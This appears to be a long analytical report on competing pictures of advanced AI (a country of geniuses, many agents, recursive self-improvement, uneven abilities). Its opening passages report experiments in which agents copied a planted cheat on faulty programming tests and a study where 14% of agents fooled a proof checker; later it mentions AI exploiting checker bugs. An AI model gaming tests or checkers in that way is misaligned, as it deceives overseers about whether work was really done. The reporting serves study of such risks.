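These results support the main safety argument for studying groups, because a model that behaves well alone may behave quite differently once it sees others cheat successfully. The experiments did not test whether a group can gain general ability that its members lack. The agents also had no common plan, and copying a neighbor is very different from thinking as one mind. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of the experiments the researcher planted the first cheat.

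The first 14 experiments, including the networks, also used only one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The networks were therefore closer to a small country of identical geniuses than to a web of different systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A mixed network might contain enough agents like Claude to slow the spread of cheating, but these results can't show whether it would.

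A separate study shows that a group of agents can split over whether to cheat. Google DeepMind researchers gave mathematical problems to 100 agents, and one agent found a way to fool the proof checker. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 14% of the agents cheated. About 24% acted as whistleblowers, according to tbreak, auditing fake proofs and warning others, but they had no tools to stop the cheating. The cause of bad behavior is harder to establish outside controlled experiments. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behavior that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board, but notes that the agents who found the board may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

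### Can many systems act as one?

*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, a forum post replying to Krier, argues that separate AIs may have no reason to stay separate. People need prices, contracts and institutions because they cannot merge their minds. An AI that had learned contract law could share that knowledge by copying the relevant parameters, as one copies a file. The post also rejects the "datacentre of geniuses" because even a country is too much like a collection of people, and it prefers the comparison to a hivemind.

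The post adds that the specialization Krier predicts has not happened, because the same few frontier models are the best at almost everything AI does well. This is a fair challenge, but Krier's argument is about cost, and a cheaper model can win a lot of business without being the best at anything.

Commenters on the post found problems with merging. An agent has limited working memory, so it cannot absorb every other agent's experience. Agents that keep learning on the job may also grow too different to exchange skills easily. Secrecy is another obstacle, because owners may keep their AIs apart even if the AIs could merge. For example, two copies of one model may work for rival law firms, and each firm will insist that its copy keep the firm's files confidential.

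The number of owners therefore matters a great deal. Farrell and colleagues warn that centralized ownership of large models could let the owners take most of the benefits. Tomašev and colleagues want rules to stop any agent, owner or group from gathering an outsized share of power and computing, which suggests they do not expect an agent market to stay decentralized by itself. If one company owned most of the agents and could change their instructions overnight, the web would differ from a country of geniuses only in having more complicated software.

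### The four positions compared

The critics disagree with each other most about how quickly AI will spread. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AGI would not shock the economy, because diffusion takes decades. Krier expects AI to spread faster than electricity did. His DeepMind colleagues make the speed depend on how cheaply firms can replace human work with agents. If replacement stays expensive, the network of agents remains sparse, and if it becomes nearly free, adoption could happen faster than safeguards can be put in place.

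The table simplifies all four positions, and people within each of them disagree on details.

| Assumption | God in a box | Country of geniuses | AI as normal technology | Many systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | One system far beyond all humans | Each copy better than top experts in most fields | Rising indefinitely, but people with good tools keep up at most important tasks | Uneven between agents, with the group able to do more than any member |
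| Speed of development | Very fast once AI does most of the work of improving itself | Smooth and fast, perhaps complete by about 2027 | Possibly fast, but the argument does not depend on it | Usually gradual, with a possible jump if coordination improves |
| Speed of deployment | Almost immediate | Large results in 5 to 10 years, slower where laws and habits interfere | Decades | Faster than electricity, depending on the cost of using agents |
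| Number of independent actors | One | One, if the copies act together | Many people and organizations using AI as a tool | Many companies, governments, users and agents |
| Who is in control | The builder, or the machine if it escapes | The owner, unless the copies have aims of their own | People, through existing institutions | Nobody alone, unless ownership becomes concentrated |

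## Would AI speed up its own development?

If AI rapidly improved itself, the country of geniuses would be a brief stage on the way to far more capable AI, as Good and Bostrom expected. Otherwise, Amodei's picture could stay accurate for years. In a footnote to his 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that the effect of self-improvement would be "smaller than you might imagine" because of the decreasing marginal returns to intelligence.

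Some readers objected that Amodei had given no reason for AI to stop at about the level of the best humans. A million AIs slightly cleverer than anyone alive would presumably start designing much cleverer ones. They could also put more thought into getting around each obstacle on his list than humanity has put into any subject so far, so it is hard to be confident that the obstacles would hold.

This is a strong objection, but it partly misses what Amodei wrote. In the same footnote he says that AI "will continue to get smarter quickly". He doubts only that the extra intelligence would accomplish much more in a world where experiments and factories take time. He could be right about that even if AI improved itself very fast. Economists have started to model the separate question of how fast it would improve.

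### The growth model

The usual model comes from economists' work on innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a simple version. The paper's many authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Call the quality of AI software *A* and the amount of research effort *E*. Then:

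*rate of change of A = E^λ × A^(1 − β)*

Here *λ* is the return to research effort. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. *λ* is lower if they duplicate one another's work. *β* is how fast ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If *β* is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

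While humans do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software means more researchers or better ones, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting that into the formula gives:

*growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)*

Growth therefore speeds up if *r* = *λ*/*β* is more than 1. The table uses *β* = 1 and an assumed first doubling time of 4.5 months, which is about how long software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency.

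| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 7.6 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 2.2 years |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 1.5 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. Even with *r* at 0.8, they take less than eight years, so software can still improve quickly when *r* is below 1.

If *r* stayed at any value above 1, software would become infinitely good in a finite time, after about 35 months if *r* were 1.2. Nobody expects this, and Chan and colleagues point out that *r* must eventually fall below 1 because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a report from the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore also consider how close software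 is to its physical limits and how much research speeds up at the moment AI takes it over.

The value of *r* determines whether growth accelerates, and *λ* − *β* determines how sharply. If *λ* is 1.4 and *β* is 1, each doubling takes 24% less time than the last. If both numbers are half as large, *r* is still 1.4, but each doubling takes only 13% less time.

### Estimates of r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* from the history of three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But the 90% intervals are very wide. The widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7, and only one of the three excludes values below 1.

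Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates and got a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. If these values were right and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace about 17 months after full automation.

The estimate of *λ* looks suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, even though some of the extra people would probably get in each other's way. A likely explanation is that computing power was growing rapidly over the same years, and some of the progress attributed to researchers came from chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say it would make the estimates of *r* too high. They also give reasons the estimates could be too low, such as leaving out most improvements developers make after a model's initial training.

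### Computing power as a limit on research

An AI researcher with a new idea usually tests it by training a model, which takes computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and similar work.

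If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, the extra researchers might be of little use because they couldn't run more experiments. Or they might plan so well that they needed far fewer experiments. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is high when replacement is easy and close to zero when more of one input is useless without more of the other.

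Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily research labor can substitute for computing power and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so an intelligence explosion could go ahead on a fixed stock of chips. In their alternative model, experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and the elasticity of substitution is about zero, so more research labor would achieve little without more chips.

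So the dispute is largely about whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in a very large model. Developers already predict some properties of large models by extrapolating from tiny ones, and a million AI researchers might get much better at it. But some of the best ideas do little at small scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and fairly small gains when it doesn't. Researchers working only with small models could easily have passed it over.

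Better algorithms reduce the compute that an experiment needs, but compute would still limit research if experiments must keep pace with the frontier. The same algorithms also make the largest training runs more efficient, so the frontier advances just as fast.

Ho and Whitfill looked at an intermediate case in which computing power accounts for about two thirds of the input to research and labor for the rest. Eight times as much labor then only doubles research output. This divides the effective return by about three, which puts even their highest central estimate well below 1.

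A shortage of chips could also limit how much developers gain from good ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to the point where the available computing power can exploit them, and progress then stops until the company buys more chips. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation for why so many past improvements have favored large models, which is that developers knew they would soon have more chips and so had little reason to look for ideas that didn't need them.

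The best way to answer this question would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and see what they produced. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could instead ask their managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

The stock of chips would also grow, because better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which companies spend on more chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, bases its argument partly on this growth. The computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit could do about ten times as much work as the year before. Together these trends could increase the number of AI researchers 25-fold every year, while human research effort grew by less than 5%. At that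 rate, Amodei's 50 million geniuses would become 1.25 billion a year later, even if AI never accelerated its own progress. But power supplies and chip factories would eventually slow this growth, and they are harder to expand quickly than software is to improve.

### More geniuses or better ones

The formula treats software quality as one number, but software can improve either by doing the same work with less computing power or by doing work it couldn't do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these two kinds of improvement. Amodei's country gets a larger population from greater efficiency, but it moves towards the god in a box only if its capability improves.

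The paper leaves aside the shortage of chips for experiments and treats research as a large set of tasks that depend on one another. Efficiency gains multiply the AI labor available for tasks that AI can already do, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only humans can do. In the simplest case, suppose humans still have to do a tenth of the work and no other task can substitute for it. Research can then go at most ten times as fast, no matter how many copies of the AI the datacenter runs. Research can speed up further only if AI learns to do some of that tenth.

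Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how to combine the two kinds of gain into a single measure. They assume that a more capable model is worth proportionally more researchers. They note that this could be too cautious, because perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can match one genius. If so, progress in capability would accelerate research more than they calculated.

Self-improvement could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run on AI chips. If these already use 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity, AI can make them at most twice as efficient, however capable it becomes. A laboratory could have a year of rapid improvements like this and then slow down, because AI had used up the easy gains and couldn't yet help with the rest. Outside observers could easily mistake that year for the start of an intelligence explosion.

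### Learning from the world outside

Some skeptics doubt that AI could improve very far inside a datacenter, even with plenty of chips. AI researchers would have to judge their new systems by test scores, and a system can get better at a test without getting better at the job the test is supposed to represent. No test is much like running a company or winning an election, and people learn to do these things largely by doing them. Realistic simulations aren't available either, and skeptics point out that scientists have had trouble simulating even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. If the skeptics are right, AI would have to work in the economy and learn from its mistakes before it could surpass people at most things, so its development could not run far ahead of its deployment.

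A good reply is that evolution shaped the human brain for problems such as hunting, yet people later used the same brain to reach the moon. AI in a datacenter needs to discover an efficient way of learning, and it might be able to do that with simulated problems that look nothing like a company or an election. Developers can also keep paying experts for data about particular jobs, without waiting for every firm to adopt AI.

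The reply shows that a datacenter might make a lot of progress alone, but not that it would make equal progress in every field. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have avoided this limit by letting models make their own attempts and checking the results automatically. The same method suits AI research, since an AI agent can change some code and quickly see whether a model trains better. In biology, feedback is slower and costs more.

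Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that the rest of the economy needs. AI needs only the narrow ones to speed up its own development. The researchers think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for narrow abilities than for broad ones, though a narrow system might discover a better way of learning that quickly improved its other abilities too.

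### How much AI research AI now does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) is one of the most detailed accounts from inside an AI laboratory. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also tested Claude on other parts. In one test, the model is given a program that trains a small AI and has to speed it up as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the original program was, and that nobody should expect the same speedup in a real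 training run.

In another test, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of the gap in a total of 800 hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

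Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64%. But when Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments at which the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgment was improving, but the 64% doesn't show that it was better than the researchers'.

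Anthropic argues that judgment may matter less than people think, because great ideas such as the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible, but it also means that a laboratory that excels at such work might still wait years for the next great idea.

Chan and colleagues cite a later Anthropic report in which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

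OpenAI has published similar claims. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company reached its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The intern can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every human day. At about the same time, Pachocki wrote in an essay that he hoped the industry would slow down.

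There are still odd gaps. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

### From code to progress

An eightfold increase in code may produce a smaller increase in progress. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect by assuming that Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not helped with the other half at all. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight.

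Kwa argues that the answer can't be much lower. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers who had spent half their time on each would have produced at most twice as much code, because they would have had no use for any more. They produced eight times as much, so the extra code must have had some value.

This works only if the researchers were spending their time sensibly and the new lines of code were as good as the old ones. AI often writes more code to do the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for that lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. People also build things they would not have bothered with before, such as a polished web page for checking on an experiment. Kwa's central guess is that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive,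 though he says some of his colleagues disagree.

Progress also depends on the supply of chips, which AI agents have not multiplied. Under a formula that gives labor slightly more weight than computing power, Kwa's 2.5-fold increase in labor makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic said in April that the effect was "well short of" a doubling.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure for their own productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also doubts the fourfold figure.

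The larger disagreement is over how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Kwa's formula gives 3.5 times. Redwood Research guesses about five times and reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight. Anthropic's estimate seems to be around 40. If Anthropic is right, labor accounts for less than a fifth of the input to research, and even very large gains in productivity would not speed up AI progress very much. The estimates differ more than tenfold, and data that only AI companies have could narrow the range considerably.

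Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to check whether the feedback loop already sustains itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall score for AI models. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about four and a half points. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of that size has to roughly double effective research, which means an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

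Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model of February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. A fourfold gain in productivity over those 16 points works out to about 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

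The calculation is rough and leaves out the extra chips that companies buy as their models improve. The 9% is also an average over a period that began when AI was barely useful for research, so the most recent points were probably worth more than the early ones.

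## Is the ability of AI general or uneven?

Amodei's definition and the usual idea of a god in a box both describe a system that is very good at nearly everything. By December 2026, AI had helped solve the most famous open problem in mathematics, but about half of the best model's work on a demanding programming test was not good enough for a software project to accept. If this unevenness lasts, neither picture will be quite right, no matter how good AI becomes at its best subjects.

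### Expert ability in mathematics and cryptography

Amodei's list of abilities includes proving unsolved theorems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers are spread out. It implies that a standard formula for counting primes is never far wrong. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula's answer must be within about 1.1 million of the true number.

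Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had confirmed:

- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib.
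- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, not a subtly easier one.
- Several independent checking programs accept the proof. Two of them come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

It is harder to say how much of the proof was Claude's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying in his announcement that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Quanta magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with results OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The OpenAI results are better evidence of what a model can do alone than the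 Riemann proof, which is better evidence of how much a model can help an expert.

The Riemann proof was one of several large results in mathematics that autumn. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof. Few people had expected progress this fast. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and a week before the proof was announced they expected it in 2035.

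Ten days later, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers. The results came from an unreleased Claude model. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

The attack is a "quasi-polynomial" algorithm, meaning that the number of steps it needs grows much more slowly than in an exponential search but still faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 1,000, an exponential method might need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with 302 digits, while a typical quasi-polynomial method might need about 10³⁰. Even that would take about 30,000 years on a machine doing a billion billion steps a second. These figures only illustrate the general idea, and the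 actual attack also requires a quantum computer far better than any that exists.

Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the attack only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards. In November 2026, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, agreed that the attack does not break the US standards, though the panel expects it to improve. Still, finding a new weakness in a system that specialists have studied for years is expert work.

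### Long projects and teams of copies

Amodei's geniuses can also work alone for weeks and cooperate in large numbers. The best evidence on whether AI can do this comes from *formalization*, which means rewriting a proof people already accept so that a computer can check it.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave occasional instructions, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

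Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a £1 million grant to spend five years on part of the same job. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he wrote that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about Fermat's theorem from Anthropic's work, because they already believed the proof. But he was excited because the work shows that AI can formalize thousands of pages of difficult research.

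A month later, the company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026), Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the agents produced 43.1 million lines of code. They did more than translate the proof, since they also had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published record.

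But in Anthropic's early attempts at Fermat, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded only after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which theorems depend on which. An agent could use the map to choose an unproved piece and work on it without knowing much about the rest.

By November a newer model needed less help. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering them. One agent led, and the other 999 took assignments from it and shared notes through an ordinary database. The team took about a ninth as long as the original team, produced a third as much output, and wrote a proof one seventh as long.

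The comparison makes the second team look somewhat better than it should. Anthropic gave it a list of 60 statements to prove, including the main milestones, along with 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. Deciding which milestones lead to a theorem is a large part of a mathematician's work. The researchers had done much of that work beforehand, which is partly why they no longer needed to guide the team during the run.

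Proofs also suit teams of copies unusually well. Once Lean accepts a proof, any other agent can use the theorem without trusting the agent that proved it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and results, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived equals with different goals and nobody in charge. Companies and hospitals involve a good deal of cooperation between equals of this kind, and a country would too.

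### Rejected code and wrong guesses

Programming is also on Amodei's list, and it is one of the things AI does best. The coding company Cognition designed its FrontierCode 2.0 test to measure whether the maintainer of a software project would accept an AI-written change into the official version. A maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read or will be hard to change later.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Maintainers also reject many human contributions, so the score does not mean the model is half as good as a person. But this rejection rate does limit how much work an employer can hand over. Suppose a change takes one person four hours to write and a colleague one hour to review. If the AI writes it first, the colleague still spends an hour reviewing, and about half the time the change is rejected and the people have to do the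 full five hours of work anyway. This averages about 3.5 hours, a saving of 29%. If maintainers accepted 90% of the AI's changes, the saving would be 70%.

Models score lower when tested on a wider range of work. The Remote Labor Index measures how much real remote work a model can complete by itself, which is close to Amodei's description of a worker with a computer and an internet connection. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic发布Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 improved on an earlier score of 17.9%.

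Models also differ in how well they recognize the limits of their knowledge. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them say they don't know. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those where it said it didn't know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October it had measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

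These figures are the share of questions a model did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. People often misread them as the share of all answers that are wrong. If two models each get 60 questions out of 100 right, one with a rate of 59% will give about 24 wrong answers and admit ignorance 16 times, while one with a rate of 4% will give about two wrong answers and admit ignorance 38 times. A model that refused every question would score zero, the best possible rate, so the rate is useful only alongside a measure of how much the model knows. It still matters because a confident wrong answer from an expert is worse than no answer, particularly for a customer who cannot tell that it is wrong.

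Another weakness is that great ability in mathematics need not bring good judgement about it, as Claude's own forecast of the Riemann result shows. Mowshowitz recounts that shortly before the announcement, a Claude model put the chance of such a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Human forecasters were badly wrong as well, so this hardly shows that people have better judgement.

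### Why automatic checking matters

The leading explanation for this pattern is that AI does best where a computer can check the answer. Automatic checking helps both in training and in use.

On some tasks, developers can train a model by letting it make thousands of attempts and reinforcing the methods that work. They can't do this for a ten-year business plan, because each result would take ten years to arrive and depend partly on luck.

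In use, a checker lets a model succeed by trying repeatedly. Suppose it has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

*1 − 0.99ⁿ*

The chance that at least one of 300 attempts is correct is about 95%. If the user has a checker, they can keep the attempt that works; otherwise they have to work out which answer to believe when about 297 of them are wrong.

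Long projects benefit even more from checking. If each of the 29,500 intermediate theorems in the Fermat proof had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody checked them, the chance that all of them were right would be less than one in a trillion. Lean checked each one, so the agents could find and fix mistakes before building on them. An AI that spends 11 days planning a hospital has no comparable way to catch its mistakes.

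OpenAI's October release shows the difference on a smaller scale. Buzzard reports in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that it contained 722 papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Three of the papers without it have since been retracted over a sign error. He warns that even Lean code needs care, because an AI might exploit a bug in the checker or prove something other than the advertised theorem. Nobody had yet systematically tested OpenAI's code for these problems.

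The Riemann proof is uneven in the way this explanation predicts. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is short or understandable to people. In ordinary mathematical prose, the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the Lean code and found no errors, then used several AI systems to help write a guide for human readers. The draft described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen statements that it does not prove. The proof passed the computer check within a day, but mathematicians may need years to extract its ideas.

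Ease of checking does not explain all of the unevenness. A computer can easily mark factual questions, yet some leading models still guess on more than half of those they get wrong. Their developers may have rewarded the wrong thing. If a training test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or an admission of ignorance, guessing can only raise a model's score. Google's figure of 4% suggests that developers can largely fix this fault if they choose to.

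### Biology, where checking is slow

Amodei's main promises are in biology and medicine, where checking an answer may take months or years. There is much less public evidence of AI's ability in laboratory work than in mathematics.

Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude rewrote more than 30 programs that scientists use to predict and design proteins and other large molecules. In just under four weeks, it made them about four times as fast on average. The faster programs are valuable to biologists, but the task was programming, and a computer can check the work by timing each new version and comparing its predictions with those of the old one.

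Anthropic had earlier tested Claude on designing *binders*, small proteins that attach to a particular target molecule and can activate or block it. Claude chose and ran the specialist design programs, with up to $10,000 of computing for each target. These programs can predict whether a design will bind, but somebody has to make and test the protein to confirm it. Anthropic and the company Adaptyv Bio have now announced a competition that will pay for laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs.

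Five thousand tests would be a large experiment for a biologist but a tiny one for a model that learns by trial and error. Binding is also among the quickest properties to test. A protein that binds in a dish may be toxic or break down before reaching the right organ, and only experiments in animals and people will show whether it treats a disease. So far, Claude has shown that it can speed up the computing in biology, which is much less than producing ten times as many major discoveries.

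Some physical work is quick to check, though. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. An engineer can switch on a circuit and know within minutes whether it works. Biology is difficult mostly because results take so long to arrive. The same should be true of much of economics and politics, where it is also often impossible to repeat an experiment.

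### Will the gaps close?

Helen Toner argues that AI may stay jagged for a long time. One of her reasons is that some tasks are much easier to check than others. Another is that some tasks depend on context a model lacks. A lawyer knows which client panics and which partner to consult, and much of this is not in the documents a model can read. More computing power will not supply information that nobody has recorded, although a model that worked in the same office for a year might learn much of it.

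Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Riemann proof. He had accepted that AI might have been solving famous problems that happened to suit it, but this was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. He thinks the same methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", and he worries most that this includes making better AI.

Toner could accept almost all of that, because the Riemann hypothesis is about as testable as a problem can be. Better evidence against her comes from weaknesses that have shrunk. Fable 5.1, the previous model, scored 32.4% on FrontierCode, 16.7 points below its successor. The length of the Riemann proof shrank even faster once somebody asked for a shorter one. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, a group at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original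 length.

People can also make more kinds of work checkable. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's theorem in 1993, specialists needed two months of intensive work to find a critical gap, and he needed another year to repair it. Now that AI can translate proofs into Lean, much of mathematics is moving from months of refereeing to automatic checks. Automated laboratories could similarly make parts of biology easier to check, and the results of 5,000 protein tests could help train the next model. It is hard to see how people could check a decision such as whether to go to war, because nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise.

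So the gaps will probably keep closing, but at very different speeds. If the slowest take decades, Amodei's country will have brilliant mathematicians and programmers who depend on human doctors, managers and diplomats. That would delay the cures he hopes for much more than the dangers he fears, because AI could become very good at hacking long before it cured Alzheimer's. Even without being a god, such a system might give its owner a large advantage over rivals whose computers it could break into.

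Lasting unevenness would also support Krier's expectation of many different systems. A business might use Fable 5.2 for difficult programming and a Gemini model where a wrong guess would be expensive. If one model became the best at everything, the business would have less reason to use several, apart from price.

If instead the gaps close within a few years, the result may still differ from Amodei's picture. AI will presumably keep improving at mathematics while it catches up elsewhere. By the time it can run a laboratory or a ministry as well as the best human, it may be so far ahead in mathematics, programming and AI research that "genius" understates its ability in those fields. There might never be a period in which AI is only slightly better than the top experts in most fields, and the country of geniuses could begin to resemble the god in a box as soon as the gaps closed.

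## How fast does ability become economic change?

The gaps in AI's ability matter more to the economy than its best results do, because the steps AI can't speed up limit how fast the whole process can go. If a building project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster, those 90 days shrink to 0.9. The other ten days, spent getting a permit and waiting for concrete to set, stay the same, so the project takes 10.9 days and goes about 9 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave those ten days, so the project could never go more than 10 times faster.

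Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. It also limited the geniuses who had to wait for their experiments. In the example, making the AI another thousand times faster would save less than a day. Halving the time for the permit and the concrete would save five days and make the project 17 times as fast as it was at first. Widening what the AI can do would help even more. If it did 99% of the work at the same speed, the project would be about 50 times as fast as it was at first.

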